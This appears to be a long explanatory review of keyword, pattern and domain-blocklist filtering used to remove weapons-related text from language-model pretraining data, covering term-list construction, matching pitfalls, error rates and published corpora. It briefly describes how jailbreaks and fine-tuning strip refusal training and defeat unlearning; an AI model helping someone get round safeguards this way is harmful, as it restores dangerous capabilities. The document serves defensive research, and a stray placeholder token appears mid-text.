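# Keyword, Blocklist and Rule-Based Filtering of Hazardous Pretraining Text

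## What rule-based hazard filtering is

Rule-based hazard filtering keeps dangerous material out of a language model's training text. A developer writes fixed rules, such as a list of words or a list of websites, and a program applies them to every document before training starts. The model trains only on what remains. The rules take no account of meaning, so they need very little computation, but this also causes most of their errors.

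A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. They first collect and clean text. During pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples while a training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, a smaller stage that uses selected examples and feedback.

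Most pretraining text comes from a web corpus, a collection of pages that automated crawlers have copied from the internet. Each document in the corpus is usually the text of one web page. Software splits documents into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model predicts. Even a modest research model uses a large corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main public study of hazard filtering, used a web corpus of about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document. A person reading one document a minute, day and night, would need about 780 years to finish, so filtering has to be automatic, and the cost of running the filter matters a great deal.

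### Removing text and teaching refusal

The more familiar safeguard comes after pretraining, when developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge largely intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports the argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

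People can get past the wrapper with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies anyway. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on chosen examples, can also remove the refusals, and anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to erase a capability from a finished model, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites many studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning defeat it.

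Filtering acts earlier, before the model learns a hazardous capability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language blog post by EleutherAI about the O'Brien study, which it led, uses bomb-making as an example. A model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little help to a bomber, even if it never refuses a question.

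The phrase is a little too strong. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, observed that users can put filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues themselves add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Ordinary, harmless fine-tuning data can be enough to weaken refusal training, sometimes by accident, but to restore filtered knowledge an attacker has to find the dangerous text and train on it, or supply it when asking.

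Developers can combine filtering with refusal training. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model with no knowledge of a subject can still learn to recognise requests it should refuse. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field, and their filtered models responded better to refusal training than an unfiltered one did.

### What counts as hazardous

In this literature, "hazardous" mostly refers to knowledge that would help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or a cyberweapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks as its examples for language models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that targeted all four CBRN categories. Some authors use the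 term more broadly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also includes child sexual abuse imagery and instructions for illegal acts in general.

None of these definitions has a clear boundary, because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning the same facts serve both protection and attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at harmful biology tasks but are also ordinary reading for people who study disease. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far a developer can remove only the harmful part.

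Most of the methods come from earlier efforts to keep obscene, hateful and pornographic text out of training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their filtering into eight strategies, including word lists and lists of banned web addresses. The best-known word list is the C4 bad-words list, a public list of mostly sexual and offensive words named after the web corpus it helped to clean. The survey is weak evidence on how many developers filter for weapons knowledge, because its search terms were words like "toxic", "hate" and "bias". The older aim persists in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes removing sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text of a new model and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus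 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, on the grounds that filters are easy to share and nobody gains from having that text in a corpus.

Targeting weapons knowledge instead of obscenity affects how the rules work. Obscene text often offends because of the words on the list, whereas a passage about weapons is hazardous because of what it explains, in vocabulary shared with hospitals, farms and school textbooks. The change of target may also alter how filtering affects the trained model. Studies of toxicity have found that models trained on cleaner text can be harder to make safe afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this holds for propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive, which a model can show without any precise information. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from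 a small subset of documents, so removing those documents should remove the knowledge. Their hypothesis would reconcile the two sets of results, and it is the main reason to treat hazard filtering separately from toxicity filtering.

### Three kinds of rule

A term list, also called a blocklist, is a fixed list of words or phrases whose presence flags a document. A program looks for each entry in the text and records whether it appears.

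A text pattern is a formula that matches a family of strings. Programmers usually write it as a regular expression, a notation in which one line can cover "pathogen", "pathogens" and "pathogenic". A pattern can also combine many keyword lists into a single search. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of health politics on Reddit, combined twelve sets of keywords into one expression and ran it over about 20 billion posts and comments. Words with more than one meaning can cause errors in such a search. In this study, "shot" matched talk of both vaccines and guns.

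Source exclusion filters pages by where they came from, usually with a domain list, which is a list of websites or web addresses whose pages the developer excludes regardless of content. *FLUX* (2026) describes a current version for web text. The program looks up each page's domain in UT1, a public blocklist, and rejects any match before examining the text. It then checks the web address against three more lists of bad words, the least strict of which requires two matches to reject a page. In a sample of one web crawl, the UT1 step removed 12,057 documents, which held 0.26% of the tokens. A domain list will miss dangerous pages on unlisted sites and will also remove any harmless pages on the sites it lists.

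The alternative to all three is a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely each document is to be hazardous. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) divides toxicity filters in much the same way, into methods based on web addresses, word lists and classifiers. Classifiers can use context, but they need more compute. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues tried, matching a list of named entities needed the least compute, while the large language model that scored best on their labelled examples needed too much to run over a whole corpus.

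### Delete or escalate

In single-stage filtering, the program deletes a flagged document immediately. In two-stage filtering, the program escalates the document to a classifier and deletes it only if the classifier also flags it. The rule, which takes little compute, then serves as a first-pass filter that runs on every document and determines which ones the classifier will score.

Two invented documents show the difference. One is a public-health notice telling restaurant staff to wash their hands because "the pathogen spreads easily on salad", and the other is a short biography of a composer. Suppose the term list contains "pathogen" and one listed term is enough to flag a document.

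Under single-stage filtering, the program deletes the notice because it contains "pathogen" and keeps the biography because it contains no listed term. Under two-stage filtering, the program sends the notice to the classifier instead. The classifier gives the whole text a low score, so the notice returns to the training data. The program still keeps the biography, and the classifier never scores it because it has no listed term.

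If the biography's subject had been a weapons chemist, and a long passage had described the work in plain words that were not on the list, both systems would have kept it. The second stage examines only the documents that the list flags, so it can restore harmless ones but cannot catch hazardous ones that the list missed. Two-stage filtering therefore never removes more hazardous text than deleting everything the same list flags.

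Developers can adjust the arrangement. O'Brien and colleagues flagged a document only if it contained two listed terms, so they would have flagged the notice only if it contained another listed term. Chen and colleagues tried running a list alongside a classifier, so that either could flag a document. That design can catch hazardous text the classifier misses, but the classifier has to score the whole corpus.

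### Measuring the errors

Four quantities describe how well a filter performs. In an invented example, a corpus holds a million documents, a thousand of them hazardous, and a term list flags about one document in twenty.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all documents that are hazardous: 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
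- **Recall** is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags: 49,950 out of 999,000, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous: 900 out of 50,850, or about 1.8%.

The last figure is low because of the base rate. Harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than true positives. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, the same list would flag 900 and 50 respectively, for a precision of about 95%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows the proportion of hazardous documents in the set.

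Adding a term to a filter list can increase both recall and false positives, but can't reduce either. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models trained on it, researchers wrote a term list by hand to find stories and essays about misbehaving AI, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They wanted the list to flag all 230 relevant examples in a set they had labelled, while filtering less than 10% of the training data. The 10% limit is a practical substitute for a limit on the false-positive rate, since nobody has labelled the whole corpus. When hazardous documents are rare, the share of all documents that a list flags is close to the share of harmless documents that it flags.

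### WMDP and proxy documents

Researchers need examples of hazardous text to measure a filter's recall, and a test of hazardous knowledge to check whether filtering worked. Publishing either would help the people they want to stop, so they usually use a safer substitute.

The standard exam is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li and colleagues report that the published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and development cost more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues describe three levels of knowledge. The lowest is general biology, which a model should keep. The highest includes things like a recipe for smallpox, which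 appears nowhere in the test. WMDP covers the middle level, with topics such as reverse genetics, the laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses.

A low score on the benchmark suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not show that it could help, because making a weapon also takes the ability to put the facts together. Some of the questions can also be guessed. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part, where chance is 25%.

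Document sets accompany the questions. For biology there are 24,453 papers on topics close to weapons knowledge, including the papers behind the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast. All come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The papers in the smaller set are what this literature means by proxy documents. EleutherAI_placeholder

Proxy documents are almost all scientific papers, but relevant knowledge could also appear in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam question, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. A filter with high recall on the papers may therefore have lower recall on the web. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show a measurable difference in dangerous abilities.

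### Two kinds of error

Evaluating these filters requires finding out what hazardous text the rules miss and what harmless text they wrongly remove. Wrongful removals are much easier to investigate, because a reader can find them by sampling the flagged documents. In the invented corpus above, about 982 of a thousand flagged documents would be harmless. Missed documents make up only about one in 9,500 of the documents the filter kept, so a reader who sampled a thousand of those would most likely find none.

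A model may still learn from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from the occasional scraps of French left in a corpus of English documents.

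## How term lists and patterns are built and matched

A term list's errors start with the choice of terms. The fullest public account of making a list for hazardous text comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who needed one to find proxy documents in a web corpus. They had a language model propose the terms, then narrowed them down with a second prompt and a numerical test.

### Making the Deep Ignorance list

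O'Brien and colleagues used 15,231 of the WMDP proxy papers to build the list and held back 4,888 more, half for tuning the filter and half for testing it. They gave each paper to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and asked for its specialised terms, including organisms, diseases, compounds, laboratory methods and acronyms. They told the model to leave out everyday English, words common to all sciences (such as "data"), and words that the covid pandemic had made common (such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus").

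The same model then labelled each term individually, giving it a 1 if it was relevant to biological risk and a 0 if it wasn't. A term got a 1 if it met at least one criterion from a list. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the criteria when they published the prompt, and they had told the model not to give reasons, so outsiders can't check why a particular term passed. Judging terms without context at least matches how the finished list works, since the matching program also ignores the surrounding sentence.

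The numerical test removes terms that are common across biology. For each term, the researchers compared the number of proxy papers that contained it with the number of general biology papers that did, and dropped the term if the ratio was below 0.4. They chose this cut-off after trying a range of values on the tuning papers. The final list has 6,178 terms.

It is hard to say exactly what the 0.4 measures. The version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, defines it as the percentage of proxy papers containing the term divided by the number of general papers containing it, which is odd because it divides a percentage by a count. But according to the explanation that follows, proxy papers make up at least 40% of each term's occurrences. O'Brien and colleagues kept both sentences in their revised preprint. The choice of reading matters a good deal. For a term that appears in 100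 of the 15,231 proxy papers, the table shows how many of the 59,041 general papers could contain it under each reading before it would be dropped from the list.

| What the 0.4 cut-off applies to | Most general papers allowed | Proxy share of the term's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of proxy papers ÷ number of general papers (the definition as written) | 1 | 99% |
| Proxy papers ÷ all papers with the term (the explanation) | 150 | 40% |
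| Proxy papers ÷ general papers | 250 | 29% |
| Percentage of proxy papers ÷ percentage of general papers | 969 | 9% |

The 40% reading is the most likely. The definition as written would have removed almost any widely used term, yet many such terms were kept. The last reading would have kept terms less than half as common in proxy papers as in general ones, which defeats the purpose. Because general papers outnumber proxy papers by nearly four to one, a 40% share means a term has to be about 2.6 times as common per paper in the proxy set as in the general set.

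O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms. Many are obscure, such as "embecovirus" and "canarypox virus". Others are standard laboratory supplies, such as "firefly luciferase", the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Some, including "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", are quite ordinary. The sample also contains "coronaviruses", although the instructions had listed "coronavirus" as a word to avoid.

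The ratio test could not be expected to remove all of these, because it compares biology papers with other biology papers and does not measure how often a term appears in news stories or on patient forums. Only the two prompts addressed that, and they relied on the model's judgement, not on a count. Li and colleagues had also used keywords to keep the topics of the WMDP biology questions out of the general papers used for comparison. Everyday virology vocabulary is therefore probably scarcer in those papers than in biology as a whole, so the ratio makes such words look more distinctive than they are.

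### Lists written by people

The usual alternative is for someone who knows the subject to write the list. The one in *Alignment Pretraining*, which targets text about AI, has 685 terms in nine categories. Of these, 221 flag a document on their own. They include the names of AI companies and of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "transformer". The other 464 flag a document only if it contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from another category, such as "kills" or "dangerous".

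The pair rule lets the researchers use words that would match too many documents on their own, but it can still produce wrong matches because the two words may be anywhere in the document. "Goals" is listed as a negative noun, so a report on a robot football tournament would match. "Transformer" needs no partner word, so an article about electrical substations could match too. The researchers accepted such errors to improve recall, and they wrote that their rules are probably unsuitable for training a production model.

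Testing a keyword list on real text quickly shows which entries are too ambiguous. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a keyword search of prompts in eight public post-training datasets. The search was meant to measure how much cybersecurity text they contained, but a filter would use the same method to find text to delete. After a first pass with 795 keywords, the researchers stopped counting 17 of them towards a match, including "policy", "secure" and "sandbox", because they had too many other meanings. The first pass also missed text in other languages because every keyword was English, so the researchers left non-English prompts out of the analysis. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a developer filtering hazardous text would have to translate the list or screen those documents another way.

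Some term lists combine statistics with expert review. *EGS* (2026), a safety framework for language models used in education, ranked candidate words by a risk score and kept the top 5%, which gave a better F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) than the top 1%, 10% or 20%. Experts then deleted noisy terms and added missing ones, leaving 350 terms. Some of the highest-ranked phrases also appear in pupils' legitimate questions, such as one about the difference between free speech and "hate speech", so *EGS* removed these phrases or gave them less weight.

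A narrower option is to list only named entities (the proper names of particular things), as Chen and colleagues did for CBRN weapons. Names have fewer innocent meanings than general vocabulary, but a document can explain a dangerous method without using any of the names. The broader Deep Ignorance list catches nearly all of the labelled proxy papers but also flags many harmless documents.

### Preparing the text

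Computers compare characters by their code numbers, so "Virus" and "virus" are different strings. Most filters therefore begin with case folding, which converts both the list and the document to lower case. Every term in the published Deep Ignorance sample is in lower case, which suggests that O'Brien and colleagues did this too.

Case folding discards some useful information. Security specialists write "APT" for an advanced persistent threat, a long-running intrusion by a skilled group, but in lower case it is the English word "apt". "DOS", for denial of service, becomes "dos", the Spanish word for "two". Both were among the ambiguous keywords in the security search. Developers occasionally make matching case-sensitive on purpose. NVIDIA documents a rule in its data-cleaning software that looks for common English words in lower case only, so that text written entirely in capitals fails the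 check.

Matching can also fail because Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, often has more than one way to write text that looks the same. An "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode normalisation converts such variants to one form. A more aggressive version also replaces special symbols with plain letters, so that "™" becomes "TM". One entry in the Deep Ignorance sample begins "opaltm", almost certainly from the brand name Opal™. A page containing "™" will match this entry only if the program converts the page in the same way.

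Normalisation doesn't turn a long dash into a hyphen or correct spelling. The sample includes "in situ hybridisation", which won't match the American "hybridization" unless the list has that spelling too. It also includes "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis", the name of an immune disorder with one "i" missing, which will match only pages with the same misspelling. A line break in the middle of a phrase can also prevent a match. In the security search, the researchers first standardised spaces and special characters, and deleted web and email addresses.

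### Whole words, substrings and patterns

Substring matching looks for a term anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. Whole-word matching requires the term to begin and end at the edge of a word. A programmer using regular expressions can choose between the two for each entry.

One harmless example is a list from Google that programmers can install to block certain words from being added to their code. Its entry `gr[ae]y.?list` matches "graylist", "greylist", "grey list" and "grey-list", because the square brackets accept either vowel and `.?` allows one optional character. The symbol `\b` stands for the edge of a word, so `\bhe\b` matches "he" but not "the". The entry `native` has no `\b`, so it would also match "alternative".

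In another copy of the list, Google uses `\bnative`, which matches only at the start of a word, so it excludes "alternative" but still covers "natively". The entry `mitm`, short for "man in the middle" attack, has no `\b` in either copy, so it would match "commitment".

Shorter terms are more likely to match inside other words by accident. *Alignment Pretraining* includes "ai" among its entity words, which also occurs in "said", "again" and "email". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents. That share would almost certainly have been far higher if "ai" had matched inside other words, so the patterns presumably matched it only as a whole word.

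Whole-word matching also makes errors, mostly misses. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes experiments in which the training examples were not supposed to name the behaviour under study. The researchers wrote 7 to 45 forbidden strings for each behaviour, and most of their methods removed any example with a whole-word match, ignoring case. For drunk driving, the strings included "car". A whole-word search for "car" ignores "scar" and "care", but it also misses "cars" unless the plural is listed separately. Similarly, the entry "coronaviruses" in the Deep Ignorance sample won't match the singular under either whole-word or substring matching.

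Punctuation in a term can also break a pattern. The sample contains "aav2/2(7m8)", which appears to be the name of a virus modified to carry genes into cells. Round brackets have a special meaning in regular expressions, so the name pasted in unchanged matches "aav2/27m8" instead. `\b` works only next to a letter, digit or underscore, so a pattern with `\b` after the closing bracket fails when a space follows the name, as it usually does.

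Some languages, such as Chinese, don't put spaces between words. OpenDCAI, a project that publishes data-preparation software, lets users of its blocklist filter choose between splitting text at spaces and using a tokenizer, a program that finds where each word begins and ends. Splitting at spaces is the default and is faster, but even in English it can leave a comma attached to a word, and "pathogen," would not match the blocklist term "pathogen".

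Regular expressions are most useful for identifiers with a fixed format. Publicly known software flaws have CVE numbers, which consist of the letters "CVE", a year and a serial number. The pattern `CVE-[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{4,6}` matches "CVE-" followed by four digits, a hyphen and four to six more digits. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that uses a pattern of this kind to find reference documents for a model to read. The pattern also matches the numbers of flaws discovered later, which a fixed list would miss.

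Biology has few identifiers this convenient. The Deep Ignorance sample includes "kc207813", which has the format of an accession number, the label a public database gives a stored genetic sequence. A pattern for all such numbers would be easy to write, but it would match papers on wheat genetics as readily as papers on dangerous viruses.

### Searching for thousands of terms at once

Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, showed how to find every term on a list in a single pass through a document. A simpler program would search each document once for every entry, or 6,178 times for the Deep Ignorance list. They used their method in a program for searching library citations, which became five to ten times faster.

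The program first arranges the terms in a tree, in which terms that begin with the same letters share a branch. In Aho and Corasick's example, the terms are "he", "she", "his" and "hers". "Hers" continues the branch for "he", and "his" shares its first letter. The program then adds fallback links for when the next letter of the text doesn't continue the current branch. Each link leads to the longest ending of the letters just matched that also begins a term, so the program can continue from there without rereading earlier letters.

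Here is the search on the word "ushers":

| Letter read | Current match | Terms reported |
|---|---|---|
| u | (none) | |
| s | s | |
| h | sh | |
| e | she | she, he |
| r | her | |
| s | hers | hers |

When the program reaches the "r", it falls back from "she" to "he", because no term begins with "sher". The letters "he" are both the end of what it has matched and the start of "hers", so it can then match the "r".

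The program takes seven steps to read six letters, one for each letter and one for the fallback. Aho and Corasick proved that a text of n characters always takes fewer than 2n steps, however many terms are on the list, though a longer list needs more memory and takes longer to set up. O'Brien and colleagues describe their first stage only as string lookups, which run on ordinary processors and are easy to divide among many machines.

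The algorithm finds substrings, so a program that needs whole words has to check the characters on either side of each match. In "ushers", for example, none of the three terms it finds is a whole word.

### From hits to a decision

After finding hits in a document, the program uses a scoring rule to determine whether to flag it. The strictest rule flags any document with at least one hit. This rule suits terms with almost no innocent use, and *Alignment Pretraining* uses it for its 221 immediate terms.

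A common alternative requires at least k hits, which reduces errors caused by words with several meanings. O'Brien and colleagues use a rule of this kind with two terms, but again describe it inconsistently. The ICLR version describes a search for "two or more" listed terms, then gives the share of documents that passed because they did not contain "more than two". The two wordings differ in how they treat documents with exactly two listed terms. The rule they ran was very likely two or more, since an appendix to the preprint and their blog post summary both give that threshold.

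Software settings can be ambiguous in the same way. OpenDCAI's filter has a default threshold of 1, but this is the number of hits allowed, so the filter removes a document only at the second hit. The security search also used a threshold of 1, but there a single hit must have been enough, because the flagged prompts in one dataset averaged only 1.2 hits.

A developer also has to decide what counts as a separate hit. With substring matching, the word "ushers" produces three hits from Aho and Corasick's four terms, enough to trigger a two-hit rule. The same thing can happen when a long technical name contains a shorter listed term. Counting each term once and discarding hits that lie inside longer ones would give a cleaner measure. Even then, several hits may be weak evidence. One prompt in the security search matched four keywords, "decryption", "mitre", "nist" and "security", but was a request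 for a free-verse poem about security controls as the guardians of a fortress.

Weighting hits makes some terms count more than others, so a developer can keep an ambiguous word on the list at a low weight instead of deleting it. Words that suggest a text is harmless can have positive weights. The source code of a spam filter from SWI-Prolog, a programming-language project, gives each blocked word −50 points and each built-in command of the language +20. It also carries part of a penalty over to the next word, halving it each time, so blocked words close together lower the score more than scattered ones. The first blocked word counts twice because of this carry-over, which takes the score to −100, the lowest final score possible. Positive weights would be risky in a hazard filter, since a dangerous passage could get through the filter if enough harmless text surrounded it.

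Density is the number of hits divided by the length of the document, and it is the measure that Chen and colleagues used for their named entities. Long documents collect more hits by chance, which a density rule corrects for. Three invented documents show how the rules differ:

| Document | Words | Hits | Any hit | At least two hits | At least one hit per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene notice | 60 | 1 | Flag | Keep | Flag |
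| Textbook chapter | 6,000 | 6 | Flag | Flag | Keep |
| Laboratory summary | 200 | 3 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The density rule keeps the chapter, but it would also keep it if all six hits came from one hazardous page. The rule can also wrongly flag a short text, because one word can make up a large part of it. In the security search, flagged prompts from the Alpaca dataset averaged 1.2 hits and a density of 14.43%, while those from OpenOrca averaged 1.4 hits and a density of 0.8%. A developer can limit both problems by scoring a document in sections. NVIDIA's software does this for boilerplate, discarding a document if more than 40% of its paragraphs contain a listed string such as "terms of use" or "privacy policy". For hazardous text, it would make more sense to flag a document based on its worst section, because one bad section may be enough to make the document hazardous.

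### Markers that authors add themselves

All of these methods infer what a document is about from its vocabulary. A canary string makes that inference unnecessary. It is a unique run of characters that an author puts in a document so that developers can find the document and leave it out of training.

The practice began with tests for language models, which are not useful if a model has already been trained on the answers. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces it to BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks published in 2022. The BIG-bench tasks, and discussions of them, were supposed to include one string of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Many later benchmarks put that string inside their own longer marker, so a developer who searches only for the BIG-bench string also excludes those benchmarks, even without having heard of them.

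A long random string practically never appears by accident, so a match is excellent evidence that someone wanted the page excluded. But the string is often lost when text is copied. Someone who quotes a single test question on a forum has no reason to include the string, and software that extracts the main text from a web page may drop it or break it across two lines. Developers can also search for the test questions themselves, which catches copies that have lost the string.

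The developer also has to run the search, which is voluntary. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes checking for lapses by asking the finished model to reproduce the string. If it can, the string was probably in its training text, but the test itself may not have been, because the model could have learned the string from a page that discussed it without including the test.

For hazardous material, canary strings depend on the authors' cooperation. A biosecurity laboratory could mark its own papers so that a developer could easily exclude them, but someone who posts instructions for a weapon is unlikely to add a marker. A shared marker would also let anyone find dangerous documents by searching for it, a drawback that doesn't apply to test questions.

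## Rules found in published corpora and developer reports

Most rules that developers have publicly described target pornography, spam and malware, and they are cruder than the Deep Ignorance list. They are still useful evidence because developers have run them on hundreds of millions of pages and, in a few cases, checked the results by hand.

### The C4 rule

In 2019, Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to train the language model T5. One of their cleaning rules was a single-stage filter that dropped every page containing even one word on the C4 bad-words list.

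The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company that used it to keep rude words out of its search box's autocomplete suggestions. An unnecessary entry does little harm there, because the customer can still type the word in full. In C4, the same entry deletes every page that uses the word, however long the page is, including some medical and legal texts.

Stranisci and Hardmeier describe this strategy as flagging sentences, which is how they applied the list in their own tests on recent web text, but C4's rule works on whole pages. The entries that matched most often in their samples were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Instructions for a weapon need none of these words, so the rule does not protect against them. Later developers have copied the method or explained why they didn't.

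*FLUX* reports results for its pipeline with and without the C4 rule. An early version combined the rule with standard quality filters and left 23.4 billion tokens after deduplication. The final version dropped the rule, added several filters of other kinds, and left 27.2 billion. The added filters only delete text, so the extra 16% very likely comes from dropping the rule. A model trained on the final version also had a higher average score on nine general benchmarks, 45.45 against 44.24. However, the other filters may explain that gain, and none of the benchmarks tests for offensive output or weapons knowledge.

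*WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes filtering an English web corpus with a list of 36,289 blocked words. Its developers tried to leave out words that would delete too much text, then added two classifiers, one for toxicity and one for pornography, to catch what the list missed.

### How a domain list works

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe a corpus of five trillion tokens that they filtered for adult content using only each page's web address. They avoided filtering on the text because word lists like C4's remove too many medical and legal pages, and classifiers tend to remove too much text from minority groups. Filtering by address also saves computing time, because the program can reject a page before extracting its text.

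Their main tool was a list of 4.6 million domains taken from UT1, which the Université Toulouse Capitole publishes. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* that schools are its usual users. Fabrice Prigent maintains UT1 and updates it two or three times a week. People contribute some entries, and robots find others by searching the web and exploring addresses already on the list. Parts of it have also come from other lists. An older description of the files on npm, a software-sharing site, credits the phishing entries to the blocklist SURBL.

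UT1 sorts its entries into categories such as pornography and astrology. Each category can list whole domains and individual URLs, so a filter can block an entire pornographic site but only certain pages of a social network.

Pipelines differ in which part of the address they look up. In `https://blog.example.org/post`, the full host name is `blog.example.org` and the registered domain is `example.org`. FLUX looks up only the registered domain. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a model that answers search queries with web addresses, looks up the full host name and every domain above it.

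The difference matters for sites that host many people's pages. If UT1 lists `blog.example.org`, the broader check finds it, but FLUX looks up only `example.org`, finds no match and keeps the page. If UT1 lists `example.org`, both methods reject every blog on the site, including the harmless ones.

### Errors in domain lists

A single wrong entry can therefore remove thousands of pages. Penedo and colleagues tested the list on 832 million pages, and 6.04 million (0.73%) matched. Fewer than 100 domains were listed by mistake, but they accounted for a significant portion of the matches because they included blogging platforms and popular culture sites. The researchers inspected every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages and removed the harmless ones from the list.

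Checks of this kind take little work because a few large sites cause much of the damage. A term list's errors are harder to correct because they are spread over many unrelated sites. But the check leaves smaller mistakes in place, so a harmless site with 3,000 pages would have stayed on the blocklist unless someone happened to notice it.

Abadji and colleagues looked at individual pages instead, applying UT1's adult category, then about 3.7 million entries, to a new version of OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus. OSCAR labels the matching pages and leaves users to decide whether to delete them. In a French sample, the list flagged 32,870 of 52 million documents. The researchers read the first 100 and judged 77 to be sexually explicit, a precision of 77%. Two of the 23 errors came from LGBTQI+ sites, and one such site, tetu.com, accounted for 1,063 of the flagged documents in the whole French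 sample.

Most of the errors were on sites that did not belong on the list, and the researchers suspected that these domains had hosted pornography before changing hands. Old entries are common in such lists. The firewall project IPFire's *Violence* page reports that 39% of the 266 domains in UT1's violence category are dead. A dead entry is useless to a school, but it may still be needed for a training corpus because an old crawl can contain pages from before the site closed. The entry becomes a mistake if a new owner uses the domain for something else.

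A developer's copy of the list can also be out of date, even if Prigent updates the original often. The *UT-1 Blocklist* page on Docs.rs, which documents a software library for searching the list, tells users to download new versions by hand.

Abadji and colleagues did not measure the UT1 list's recall, but they suspected it was low. An earlier study had found a larger share of adult content in a previous version of OSCAR than UT1 flagged in the new one. This comparison is only weak evidence, since the two versions came from different crawls.

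### Building a domain list from page content

A developer can extend a domain list by checking the words on each site's pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a list that starts with UT1, which covers only some Japanese sites. The researchers added any site where the share of pages containing banned expressions was above 0.005, presumably half a percent, and used a lower threshold of 0.001 for pages naming a dating site. They set both thresholds by hand and favoured recall, accepting that the list would include many harmless sites.

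This method uses a term list to find suspicious sites and then excludes everything on them. It can therefore remove pages that contain none of the terms, which is an advantage on a site devoted to one subject. With weapons vocabulary, it could find sites that no maintainer has listed yet, but it would probably also select virology journals and university biology departments, where such technical terms are common.

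### Words in the address

Domain lists miss new sites, so some pipelines also search URLs for suspicious words. *101 Billion Arabic Words Dataset* (2024) describes a simple version with two passes. The first looks for any word on a fixed list, and the second applies further checks with a ready-made filtering program.

RefinedWeb and FLUX both use three word lists of different severity, named "strict", "hard" and "soft". However, "strict" and "hard" mean nearly opposite things in the two pipelines.

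| List | RefinedWeb rejects a page for | FLUX rejects a page for | Documents removed in FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | One listed string anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word | One listed word between hyphens or full stops | 343 |
| Hard | One listed whole word | One listed string anywhere in the address | 2,545 |
| Soft | Two listed words | Two listed strings | 396 |

Penedo and colleagues designed their strict rule to catch sites that try to evade filters by breaking up a word with punctuation. In their example, the rule matches a banned word in an address despite a full stop and a hyphen in the middle of the word. Because the rule ignores word boundaries, they restricted its list to unmistakable terms and left out "ass", which would match "massachusetts". Their soft list holds words that are suspicious only in combination, so a medical page with one such word in its address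 stays in the corpus.

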